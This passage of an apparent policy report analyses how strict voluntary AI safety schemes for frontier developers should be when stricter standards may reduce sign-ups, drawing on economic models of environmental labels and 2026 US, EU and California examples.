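# How strict a voluntary AI safety scheme should be when strictness costs sign-ups

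## Voluntary AI safety schemes and the designer's problem

A voluntary AI safety scheme is a programme whose safety requirements bind only the companies that choose to join. Governments, industry bodies and private groups all run such schemes. The requirements, which together make up the scheme's standard, might cover how a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, how it protects the model from theft, or whom it informs after an accident. Members usually get something in return, such as a place on a public list, a certificate to show customers or, sometimes, easier dealings with a regulator.

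The voluntary schemes discussed here are for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The schemes aim to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass casualties, comparable damage or a lasting loss of human control. A scheme's designer has to decide how strict to make the standard. A stricter standard improves safety more at each company that joins, but it also costs more to meet, so fewer companies may join. Economists had studied this trade-off in environmental labels for goods such as timber and tuna before designers of AI schemes faced it.

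### Three kinds of scheme

The lightest kind of voluntary scheme is a signed pledge. Company leaders sign a list of commitments, with little except their reputation to hold them to it. A recent example is the White House accord that executives of six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Companies can choose whether to sign a code of practice with official standing, but a regulator accepts adherence to the code as evidence that a signatory meets a separate legal duty. The EU has such a code for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A developer that refuses to sign still has the legal duty and must prove compliance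 some other way.

Certification adds a verifier, an outside body that checks whether developers meet the standard and vouches for those that do. California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 813, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a framework for private bodies that assess AI systems.

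The law's name for such a body is an independent verification organization (IVO), a private verifier that a government approves to assess AI systems or developers. In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the full model, describes how it would work. A state first licenses several expert-staffed verifiers with no ties to the industry. It also sets the outcomes it wants, as safety goals or levels of risk, and leaves the methods to the verifiers. Each verifier then develops technical criteria for judging whether a developer has done enough to reach those outcomes. Developers that want the certificate submit their models. Those that pass may display a seal of approval, and the state can add a legal reward such as some protection from lawsuits. A model loses its certificate if it later falls short, and a verifier loses its licence if it is no longer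 independent.

Under this arrangement, the state decides in general terms what counts as safe enough, and private verifiers decide what that means for a given model, so they determine much of the scheme's strictness. California enacted a more modest scheme than the blueprint. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state approves verifiers but does not endorse any AI system, and developers do not have to hire a verifier.

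### Why designers use voluntary schemes

A designer who takes catastrophic risk seriously may still make membership optional, often because they have no power to require it. Private groups never have that power, and governments sometimes lack it too. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, a 2014 economics paper, Fischer and Lyon describe how a coalition that included Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund launched the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, after nations had failed to sign a global forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit. Trade law also made it hard for any one government to regulate how producers abroad worked, which left a voluntary label as the remaining option.

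American federal policy on AI was in a comparable position in 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September accord as a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and the president opposed to federal legislation. But that political obstacle does not exist everywhere, and states can evidently compel audits by law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California's optional framework alongside an Illinois law of the same year that requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits.

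Speed is another reason. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep pace with the technology, whereas verifiers could revise their criteria as models change, without waiting for a new statute. But voluntary schemes are fast partly because some leave out checking, which takes time to set up. The White House accord was a pledge and needed only a meeting and some signatures. California, by contrast, gave its agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers, almost sixteen months after the governor signed the law.

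Another reason is that the companies hold most of the technical knowledge. Duball records that Trump gave reporters a version of this reason, saying that the models are very complex and hard for someone from outside to get into. A scheme that companies help to write can draw on what their engineers know. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

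Strictly, though, this argument supports consulting companies, which a legislature can do before it passes a binding law. It supports optional membership only if companies would tell a voluntary body things they would keep from a regulator. They may well do so, but they also have an interest in an easy standard. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, argues that outside assessment could reduce such conflicts of interest, but that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. This difficulty limits a voluntary standard as much as a legal one, because developers can't be held to a level of safety that nobody knows how to test.

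Another worry about compulsion is that it would favour established companies over newcomers. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted this fear about licensing and judged it impractical to make certification mandatory for every AI system. It suggested that a sufficiently rigorous and independent voluntary scheme could lead companies to compete on trustworthiness. The report also found strong support among some commenters for licensing high-risk models, and OpenAI was among those in favour. The worry about newcomers is stronger for a rule covering the whole market than for one covering only the handful of companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

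A voluntary scheme may also affect the chances of a compulsory one, which these reasons leave out. Fischer and Lyon cite a 2004 model by Heyes and Maxwell in which a voluntary label can leave society worse off by reducing political support for a mandatory standard that would have done more good. In that model, the label and the government standard together do better than either alone. Reactions to the White House accord show how a voluntary scheme might weaken that support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished.

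### What makes a scheme strict

It helps to divide a scheme's stringency, meaning how much it demands, into four parts.

- **Height of the standard** is the level of safety that a member must reach. A scheme might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or it might only ask the developer to publish its test results on the matter.
- **Scope** is what the standard covers: which risks, which models, and whether the requirements begin in training or only at release.
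- **Depth of checking** runs from taking the developer's word to giving outsiders access to its internal systems.
- **Penalty** is what a member suffers for falling short. It might lose its place on a list, or a legal benefit, or nothing.

A scheme can be demanding on one of these and undemanding on another, and the White House accord is an example. Its scope is fairly wide, since Mascellino describes it as covering both training and deployment and listing risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The checking is deep on paper. An internal team tests whether the developer's controls work, an external auditor tests them again, and an independent board committee hears from both. The height is much harder to determine, because companies are to "monitor" capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends), and Duball calls the requirements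 for outside assessment broad. As for a penalty, the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump described the commitments as "morally binding". People who call the accord light-touch and people who point to its four layers of control can both be right, because they are describing different parts of it.

The parts also depend on each other. If a developer expects no inspection and no penalty, it can sign up to a very high standard without doing much to meet it, so its signature is weak evidence of how it will behave. It may have to do more under a modest standard with real inspections. A designer can therefore relax one part, such as scope, to keep another strict. The EU code already allows a little of this, since a developer can sign the safety chapter without the chapters on transparency and copyright, as xAI did.

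Economic models mostly set this complication aside. In Fischer and Lyon's model, the standard is a single number, the level of environmental improvement a firm must reach, and checking is assumed to be perfect, so labels are always accurate. Varying only the required level is a reasonable way to isolate the trade-off, but conclusions about that level may not apply to audits or penalties.

### Two ways to count members

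Participation also has two measures, the number of developers in the scheme and the share of total risk those developers account for. The two roughly agree in an industry of many similar firms, but they can differ widely when a few developers train the most capable models and the rest train much weaker ones.

Suppose ten companies develop AI. Two of them together account for 80% of the catastrophic risk, and the other eight account for 2.5% each (these figures are invented). A scheme that signs up the eight smaller companies covers 80% of the companies but only 20% of the risk. A scheme that signs up only the two large ones covers 80% of the risk, but it would sound less successful in a press release because it has only 20% of the companies.

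A similar point applies to the EU code. The European Commission lists 21companies that have signed it in full, including Google, OpenAI and much smaller firms, and notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the "small number" of providers with the most advanced models. The list would shrink to 20 if either OpenAI or Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, withdrew, but OpenAI's withdrawal would matter much more for catastrophic risk.

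Share of risk is the measure that matters for preventing a catastrophe, but nobody can observe it. As CDT points out, there is little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise, let alone on how to divide them among companies. Capability is a rough guide, but a careless developer with the second-best model might be more dangerous than a careful one with the best. So anyone judging a scheme has to look at which companies have signed and estimate roughly how much of the risk each one accounts for.

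### The dilemma

Bernstein and Cashore clearly described the designer's problem for product labels in 2007, long before these AI schemes existed. As Fischer and Lyon report it, only a small fraction of the firms in an industry can meet a strict standard, but a standard that most mainstream firms can meet may be too loose to improve the environment much.

Forestry has both strict and more flexible voluntary labels. A year after environmental groups launched the Forest Stewardship Council, the American Forest and Paper Association set up a rival label that gave its members more flexibility. As one would expect, the more flexible labels covered more land. By about 2012, according to Fischer and Lyon, the Council's label covered 143 million hectares, while the industry label and its allies covered 232 million. Yet all the labels together covered only about 13% of the world's productive forests,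 so most remained uncertified even with a looser standard available.

A hypothetical example shows why neither a very strict nor a very lax standard is a safe choice. Suppose a strict standard removes 80% of each member's risk but attracts only developers that account for a tenth of all risk. Total risk falls by 8%, provided that the companies outside carry on as before. A lax standard that removes 5% of each member's risk and attracts every developer lowers the total by 5%. A middling one that removes 40% and attracts developers with half the risk lowers it by 20%. But the strict standard would do best if it also attracted developers with half the risk, because the total would then fall by 40%. The best choice therefore depends on how quickly participation drops as the standard rises, and on which developers drop out.

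The dilemma is sharper in frontier AI than in forestry. Fischer and Lyon assume a large number of competing firms, so the loss of any one hardly matters, whereas a single refusal by a leading AI developer could leave much of the risk outside the scheme. AI developers are also less likely to stay out because they are unable to comply. A company that can pay for frontier training can probably pay for an audit, so if it refuses to join, the more likely reason is that it does not want the delay or the scrutiny. Finally, a well-managed hectare of forest is a gain whatever the neighbours do, but one AI developer could cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. Strictness and the number of signatories therefore cannot settle whether a scheme is good, and the designer has to ask which standard would lower catastrophic risk most, given which developers would join.

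## How a developer decides to join, and how sign-ups fall as the standard rises

A developer joins a voluntary scheme if it expects to be at least as well off inside as outside. Economists call this the participation condition. Whether a stricter standard drives members away depends on how it changes that comparison. Fischer and Lyon worked this out for environmental labels. Most of their paper is about competition between two labels, but they start with a single label, which is enough to show where the trade-off comes from.

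### One firm's decision

The model describes an industry with a very large number of firms, each of which can improve its environmental record by some amount s. Improvement costs a firm θ (theta) per unit, or θ times s in total, and θ is lower for some firms than for others. Everyone knows how θ varies across the industry, but outsiders can't tell what any particular firm's θ is.

Buyers prefer greener goods. They will pay a price p(s) for a product they know has improvement level s, and p(0) for an ordinary one. The price rises with s, but each extra unit of improvement adds less than the last. But buyers can't see s themselves. Without a label, a firm that improved would still get only p(0), so no firm improves.

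Now suppose that an organisation offers a label to every firm that reaches level s. A firm joins if

p(s) − θs ≥ p(0)

The left side is what the firm earns with the label after paying for the improvement, and the right side is what it earns without the label. Rearranging gives the highest unit cost at which joining still pays, the cutoff θ(s):

θ(s) = (p(s) − p(0)) / s

The numerator is the total reward for joining, so dividing it by s gives the reward per unit of improvement. Firms join only if each unit of improvement costs them less than that.

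The cutoff θ(s) falls as the standard s rises, because each extra unit of s adds less to the price than the one before, which lowers the average reward per unit. The firms with the highest unit costs therefore leave first. If F(c) is the share of firms whose unit cost is at most c, then the share that joins at standard s is F(θ(s)), called the participation curve. At a high enough standard, even the firm with the lowest cost stays out.

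Sign-ups fall as the standard rises only if the reward grows more slowly than the cost. If doubling the standard always doubled the reward, θ(s) would not change, and the scheme would lose no members by raising the standard.

### Who writes the standard

Fischer and Lyon compare two sponsors, meaning organisations that might set the standard. One, an environmental group, wants to maximise total improvement. Every member improves by exactly s, so the total is s·F(θ(s)), the standard multiplied by the share of firms that join.

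When the group raises the standard slightly, every firm that stays improves a little more. But some firms at the cutoff leave, and each takes its whole improvement s with it. The group keeps raising the standard until the loss from the leavers equals the gain from the stayers:

F(θ(s)) = s · f(θ(s)) · |θ′(s)|

Here f is the density of costs, which measures how many firms have a unit cost close to a given level, and |θ′(s)| is how fast the cutoff falls as the standard s rises. If many firms have costs near the cutoff, a small increase in the standard loses many members, so the group settles on a lower standard.

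The other sponsor is a trade association that wants to maximize the industry's total profit. Losing firms at the cutoff doesn't reduce that profit, because they were only breaking even on the label. But a higher standard raises costs for the remaining members, so the association stops raising it when the extra price from a little more improvement equals its members' average unit cost.

The environmental group has a reason to set a laxer standard than the association, since it cares about departures, but also a reason to set a stricter one, since it ignores members' costs. Fischer and Lyon prove that the group always sets the stricter standard if the density of costs is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards. Roughly, this means costs bunch around one typical value, with no second cluster and no very long tail. The normal and uniform distributions are both log-concave. A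 government that cared about both profits and improvement would choose a standard between the two.

For example, suppose the price premium over an ordinary product is p(s) = s − s², and firms' unit costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cutoff is then (s − s²)/s = 1 − s, so the share of firms that join is also 1 − s. The total improvement is s(1 − s), and the members' total gain is s(1 − s)²/2.

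| Standard (s) | Share of firms that join | Total improvement | Members' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.072 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 |

The environmental group sets the standard at s = 1/2, so half the firms join and the total improvement is 1/4. The association sets it at s = 1/3, so two thirds of firms join and the total is 2/9. The group's standard is 50% stricter, but its total improvement is only an eighth larger because fewer firms join. (The table stops at s = 1/2 because above that the formula would have buyers paying less for more improvement, which the model rules out.)

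The strict standard has a larger advantage in Fischer and Lyon's example. They use a price that keeps rising with the standard, p(s) = ln(1 + s), and unit costs spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The environmental group sets a standard of 9.0 and attracts 15.6% of firms, while the association sets 2.16 and attracts 43.2%. Multiplying the standard by the share of firms gives about 1.40 for the group and 0.93 for the association, so the stricter label does about 50% more good with about a third as many members.

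Sign-ups also depend heavily on how the reward for joining grows as the standard rises. In simulations where most firms have middling costs, Fischer and Lyon keep the costs fixed and vary only how the price rises with improvement. When much of the reward comes at low standards, the environmental group's label attracts 80% of firms and the association's attracts all of them. When the reward builds up slowly, the figures are 16% and 23%. So a designer who knew every developer's costs still couldn't predict sign-ups without knowing what membership is worth at each level of the standard.

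### When there are only a few developers

For an AI scheme, s is the cut in catastrophic risk that the standard requires of each member, and θ is a developer's cost per unit of that cut. The participation condition still holds, but the participation curve is no longer smooth because there are so few frontier developers.

In 2026, for example, the US government was asking developers to let officials examine their most capable AI models before release. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give early access in May. That left Meta as the only major US developer not taking part, so participation among these six companies could rise only from five to six.

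Meta told reporters in June that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). In August it was among the companies that agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review (Fortune, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta joined because the terms had become easier. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that even the range of models it covered was unclear. Estimating a participation curve requires knowing both who joined and what they agreed to do, and here only the names are public.

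Losing one large developer can outweigh the benefit of a stricter standard. Suppose that one developer accounts for 40% of all risk and leaves once the standard, s, passes 0.4, while the others stay until 0.5. At s = 0.4 everyone is a member, and total risk falls by 40%. At s = 0.41 the large developer has left and the remaining members account for 60% of the risk, so the total falls by only about 25%. Raising the standard to 0.5, the highest the others will accept, brings the reduction back up to only 30%.

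Small mistakes therefore matter much more with one large developer than in the smooth model. In the example with s − s², a sponsor that sets the standard 10% too low, at 0.45 instead of 0.5, loses only 1% of the possible improvement. With the large developer, setting it 10% too low loses 10% of the improvement, and setting it 10% too high loses about a third. A sponsor that is unsure of that developer's limit has good reason to set the standard below its best guess.

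The large developer also gains bargaining power. In Fischer and Lyon's model, no single firm can change the standard by threatening to leave, and Fischer and Lyon list the lack of market power among their simplifications. A company with 40% of the risk can claim its limit is 0.3 when it is really 0.4, and the designer may have no way to check.

Even the result that industry sets the laxer standard can fail. Suppose ten equally risky developers all receive the reward s − s², but three have a unit cost of 0.4 and seven have a unit cost of 0.8. The seven high-cost developers join only if the standard is 0.2 or lower. A sponsor that wants the most safety chooses 0.2, because keeping all ten developers produces more safety than a stricter standard that only three would meet. A sponsor that wants the most profit chooses 0.3 and loses the seven, because they would gain almost nothing from the label.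 Costs in this example form two clusters, so they are not log-concave. Nobody knows whether real developers' costs cluster this way, but they easily could among a handful of companies with very different businesses. A standard that a few leading companies write for themselves might then be too strict to bring in the rest.

### Delay as a cost

The model assumes that each unit of improvement costs the same amount. For a frontier developer, much of the burden of joining may be lost time, which does not rise by a fixed amount with each unit of improvement.

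President Trump set up the federal framework in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence.

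In a leaked earlier draft, which Trump decided at the last moment not to sign, the government had up to 90 days for its review, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Companies had pushed to cut the period to 14 days, according to press reports that The Standard summarised. The signed order set it at 30 days. LaCasse found the shorter period to be the one significant change from the draft, although CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes broader concessions to industry, including influence over which models the reviews would cover.

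David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser who had lobbied against the draft, called the revised order "a game changer" because, as CyberScoop reports, developers could now comply without delaying their releases. If Sacks was right, the burden of review doesn't rise steadily with its length. A developer needs some time between finishing a model and selling it, and a review that fits into that time adds little burden. Each day beyond that delays the release. Sign-ups might then hardly change as the review lengthens from 10 days to 30, and drop sharply soon after. It is uncertain, however, where the drop would come. The law firm Skadden was less sure that 30 days would fit, and its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for it.

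Delay also hurts a developer less when its rivals wait too. If every leading developer holds its next model back for a month, none loses its place, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to those that don't. In Fischer and Lyon's model, a firm's cost of joining doesn't depend on who else joins, but in frontier AI, one developer's refusal could make membership more expensive for the rest, and some of them might then refuse too.

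Developers seem to have differed over the 90-day draft. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks among its reported opponents and said OpenAI had supported it. Musk denied having lobbied Trump, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to the president only after Trump had dropped the order. Anthropic praised the 30-day version. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had so far limited its Mythos model to selected partners. A review is presumably less of a burden to a company already holding a model back than to one in a hurry to release.

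This is weak evidence about participation, though, because the 90-day scheme never opened, so no company had to decide whether to join it. Delay was also not the only objection. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports a question about whether the long review would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

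### Where the reward comes from

In Fischer and Lyon's model, consumers reward firms by paying more for greener goods. Chatbot users may pay little extra for a lower chance of a catastrophe, since most of the benefit would go to everyone else. Businesses and governments are more likely to ask for a certificate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that certification may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough. It adds that labels in other sectors were effective because of the market and policy conditions around them.

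Suppose that a large customer will buy only from certified developers and doesn't look into how strict the certificate is. Joining then brings a fixed reward R at any standard, and the cutoff becomes R/s, so doubling the standard halves the cutoff. If costs again range evenly from 0 to 1, and R is 0.2, everyone joins at a standard of 0.2, half join at 0.4 and a quarter at 0.8. Total improvement is 0.2 in every case. A stricter standard changes which developers make the improvements but doesn't reduce total risk any further. It reduces total risk further only if customers give a larger reward to developers that meet a higher standard.

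Governments can offer rewards that don't depend on buyers, such as protection from lawsuits. But a government is also a customer, and it may not want every limit a developer sets. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the Trump administration barred Anthropic from selling to the US government in February 2026, after the company objected to the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Although that dispute was about how a customer could use an AI model and not about a certificate, Anthropic lost a large customer because it set stricter limits. This conflicts with the assumption, in the model of how developers decide to join, that rewards only rise as a firm does more.

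Each developer that joins may also make it harder for the rest to refuse. The model leaves this effect out, because an unlabelled firm always earns p(0), however many others have joined. In June 2026, for example, after its main rivals had agreed to federal testing, Meta was the one company that the administration was pressing by email and that newspapers were writing about.

The September 2026 White House accord is harder to fit into the model. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, *‘This is a start’*, 2026), so it is close to a standard that industry wrote for itself. It also had no legal force, whereas EU rules carry fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign, although one would expect nearly everyone to sign an accord like this.

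Microsoft had agreed to federal testing in May but did not accept the accord. Meta agreed to testing later, and its chief executive reportedly wrote the accord. If each company had a single unit cost θ, as in the model, any company willing to join the stricter of two schemes would also be willing to join the laxer one. These two companies evidently can't be ranked by a single cost. The schemes have different requirements, and a developer may find outside testing easy and a new board committee burdensome, or the reverse. It may also have reasons for signing or refusing that have little to do with cost.

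### Evidence from forests and farms

Certification of forests and farm products has a longer record, including at least one clear case of members leaving over a stricter standard. Cashore's 2015 policy brief, *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*, reports that leading forest companies in British Columbia and the Canadian Maritime provinces withdrew their support for the Forest Stewardship Council after it made its standards much tougher than public rules that were already fairly strict.

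The companies that left already faced relatively strict regulation, so a model that considered only the cost of meeting the standard would have predicted that they would stay. Cashore's explanation is that the Council was asking more of firms that had already done a good deal, and that such firms tend to leave. The brief recommends letting them in quickly with no additional hurdles. Most of the improvement would come from companies that join later, as demand for certified products grows.

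That advice depends on the scheme's goal. Cashore notes that if the aim is to develop a model standard that governments can later turn into law, only a minority of firms needs to join, and the standard can be very high. A sponsor with that aim isn't trying to maximise s·F(θ(s)) today, so having few sign-ups wouldn't mean the scheme had failed.

In *Designing for value* (2015), Winters, Kuo and colleagues looked more closely at how schemes might attract members without lowering the standard. They compared palm oil certification in Indonesia with cattle certification in Brazil. In mid-2013 they spent six weeks in each country, visiting certified and uncertified farms and interviewing 30 people and organisations in Indonesia and 24 in Brazil, including producers, campaigners, officials and scheme staff.

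The palm oil scheme belongs to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose members include growers, traders, retailers and campaign groups. Growers vote on the standard, and many campaigners consider it too weak. The scheme had certified 50 producers and covered 15% of the world's palm oil. The Sustainable Agriculture Network, a coalition of conservation groups, runs the cattle scheme. A farm must meet at least 80% of the scheme's criteria, including every critical one. Campaigners regard it as rigorous, but by April 2014 it had certified only three farms, all with the same owner, and one slaughterhouse.

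This fits Fischer and Lyon's model, which predicts a stricter standard and fewer members where campaigners are in charge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. The cattle scheme was three years younger, it covered a different product in a different country, and ranchers saw no strong sign that shoppers wanted certified beef. Winters and colleagues mention the scheme's newness as a possible reason for the low numbers.

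They also found that the cattle farms that joined were already close to the standard. Their owner had organic certification and a policy against deforestation before the scheme approached it. Fischer and Lyon assume that all firms start from the same point, so each new member adds a full s of improvement. If the first members were already nearly compliant, multiplying the standard by the number of members overstates what the scheme has achieved. The same overstatement could occur in AI if the first developers to join already test their models thoroughly.

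Winters and colleagues suggest attracting more producers by giving benefits earlier and leaving the standard unchanged. A palm oil company can join the Roundtable, attend its meetings and vote on its rules before any of its plantations is certified. It can then certify plantations one at a time, following a plan with a deadline for the rest. A rancher, by contrast, gets no official recognition until the whole farm complies. In the model, earlier benefits raise the reward for joining at a given standard, so more firms find membership worthwhile. Some of these benefits don't depend on shoppers. Certified palm oil companies valued the scheme as a system for running plantations efficiently, and banks increasingly asked for the same practices before lending.

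Early recognition made the scheme less credible. Outsiders often mistook Roundtable membership for certification, and a company could use that confusion to quiet its critics. Some members never reached full certification, and the scheme had no clear way to make them. Winters and colleagues recommend spelling out what a producer must have done at each stage, so that outsiders can tell a beginner from a company that meets the whole standard.

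Some of their other suggestions preserve less rigour than they seem to. For instance, they propose that a more lenient complaints process can attract producers in much the same way as a lower standard. That is probably true, but a member that expects lenient treatment has less reason to comply, so the scheme becomes less strict even though the written standard stays the same.

The study is a working paper that draws partly on a journal article, and it compares only two schemes. It relies on interviews and doesn't measure whether certification reduced deforestation. No one tested the main recommendation, for example by adding early benefits to the cattle scheme and counting how many ranchers joined. The recommendation is a plausible way to raise participation at a given standard, but the study doesn't show how many members it would add.

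## What a certificate tells outsiders, and when a stricter standard attracts members

So far this report has taken the reward for joining at each level of the standard as given. But customers, insurers and officials reward a certificate because of what they can infer from it, and they can infer more from one that is hard to get. A stricter standard deters sign-ups because it costs more to meet, but it may also attract them by making membership worth more.

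### What a pass proves

Suppose half of all developers are careful, half are careless, and outsiders can't tell which are which. All the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones pass a lax test. Of every 100 developers, 50 careful ones and 40 careless ones hold a certificate, so the chance that a holder is careful is 50/90, or about 56%, compared with 50% without any test. Suppose instead that the test is stricter, and 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones pass. The holders are then 45 careful developers and 5 careless ones, so the chance that a holder is careful rises to 90%.

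How strongly a certificate indicates that a developer is careful depends on the ratio of careful developers' pass rate to careless developers' pass rate. That ratio is 1.25 for the lax test and 9 for the strict one. Multiplying the odds that a developer is careful before the test (here, one to one) by the ratio gives the odds after the developer passes.

A developer also cares what outsiders think of companies without a certificate. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, an economics paper about academic journals, defines the value of a certificate as the chance that a holder is good minus the chance that a non-holder is. Let π be the share of developers that are careful, H the share of careful ones that hold a certificate, L the share of careless ones that do, and m the share of all developers that do. The value is then

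π(1 − π)(H − L) / [m(1 − m)]

| | Lax test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a holder is careful | 56% | 90% |
| Chance that a non-holder is careful | 0% | 10% |
| Holder's advantage over a non-holder | 56 points | 80 points |
| Holder's advantage over an average developer | 6 points | 40 points |

Having the lax certificate is worth 56 points even though it proves almost nothing about its holders, because any developer that fails such an easy test must be careless. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why many large companies pay for environmental and social ratings that critics consider expensive and unreliable. The companies buy them because going unrated looks bad. In one version of the model, a higher price even leads more companies to buy a rating, because only those with terrible news then go unrated.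 A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is strict.

*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) provides some experimental support for this. In its market game, people bought less when certificates were available but neither of the two sellers showed one than when no certificates existed. This happened only when typical product quality was middling. With better products, people bought more than 90% of the time whether or not they saw a certificate.

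Outsiders hold a missing certificate against a developer only if they expect good developers to have one. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) shows that the same label can lead to two different outcomes. In one, every company that qualifies keeps taking the label because going without it looks bad. In the other, no company takes it, so outsiders infer nothing from its absence, and a company that gets certified gains only from being seen as better than an average company.

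Suppose either certificate costs a developer the equivalent of 30 points. The strict scheme attracts the developers that can pass it, whatever outsiders expect, because even its smaller advantage of 40 points exceeds the cost. The lax scheme may fill up or stay empty, depending on those expectations. Every new scheme starts with no members, so a strict standard could attract developers that would ignore a lax one.

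### When the reward rises faster than the cost

Usually, though, a stricter certificate costs more. As before, let s be the standard and θ a developer's cost per unit of improvement. Let R(s) be the reward for joining and k a fixed cost of applying, such as an audit fee. A developer joins if R(s) ≥ θs + k, so the highest unit cost at which joining pays is (R(s) − k)/s. Sign-ups rise with the standard as long as

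s · R′(s) > R(s) − k

where R′(s) is the extra reward for each extra unit of strictness. In words, a 1% rise in the standard must raise the reward, after subtracting the fixed cost, by more than 1%. Fischer and Lyon's model never meets this condition, because it has no fixed cost and each extra unit of improvement earns less than the last.

When joining also carries a fixed cost, such as an audit, the laxest standard no longer attracts the most members, because the reward for meeting it is too small to cover the audit. In the earlier example, the reward was s − s² and unit costs ranged evenly from 0 to 1. With a fixed cost of 0.04, half the developers join at a standard of 0.1. The share peaks at 60% at a standard of 0.2 and falls to 42% at 0.5. Total improvement, however, is highest at 0.5, where it reaches 0.21, compared with 0.12 at 0.2.

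The reward for certification can also rise with strictness because a stricter certificate is evidence of higher quality. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) examines how the gap in average quality between holders and non-holders changes as the pass mark rises. Raising the mark lifts both averages, because the companies that lose their certificates were the worst of the holders but are better than the other non-holders. Whether the gap widens depends on how common good companies are.

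Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and most companies are near the bottom, with their number falling in a straight line to zero at the top. At a pass mark of p, the gap in average quality between companies that pass and those that don't is 2/(3(2 − p)), which grows from 1/3 to 2/3 as the mark rises from 0 to 1. If a certificate costs 1/2, any mark below 2/3 attracts nobody because the gap is smaller than the cost, while a mark of 2/3 attracts the best ninth of companies. If most companies are near the top instead, raising the mark makes the certificate worth less, because the gap shrinks from 2/3 to 1/3.

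Fourie finds the same dependence in a journal whose experts have time to read only a quarter of the papers it receives. The journal can reject the rest unread or put them through a cruder screening tool. If one paper in five is good, rejecting the rest makes acceptance worth more (0.84 against 0.52). If three in five are good, screening them makes acceptance worth more (0.64 against 0.47), because rejecting them unread would turn away so many good papers that rejection would barely count against a paper. An AI verifier with too few qualified staff would have the same problem if it refused every developer it had no time to assess.

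So strictness raises the reward most when careful developers are rare, and nobody knows whether they are rare. A lax standard may still put off the best companies. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that if outsiders have some information of their own, then among companies with good news, the weakest gain most from announcing it, so announcing it can look bad. If the standard is difficult enough, every company that meets it says so. By this reasoning, a leading developer might decline to display a certificate that its weakest rival also holds.

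These results about what a certificate proves take each company's quality as fixed. A strict certificate that only careful developers seek helps outsiders find them but doesn't make any developer safer. It lowers catastrophic risk only if outsiders move their business away from careless developers or careless developers improve to pass.

### Reputation as a club good

In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) let firms improve in order to join, and they also count the benefit to everyone else. They treat a voluntary scheme as a club. Its members share a good reputation, which one member can use without using it up, and which the sponsor can withhold from non-members. Unlike an ordinary club, the scheme also benefits people who have nothing to do with it, since they breathe the cleaner air. If n out of N identical firms join and each improves by s, social welfare is

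W = n[f(s) − αs − c(n)] + Nβg(ns)

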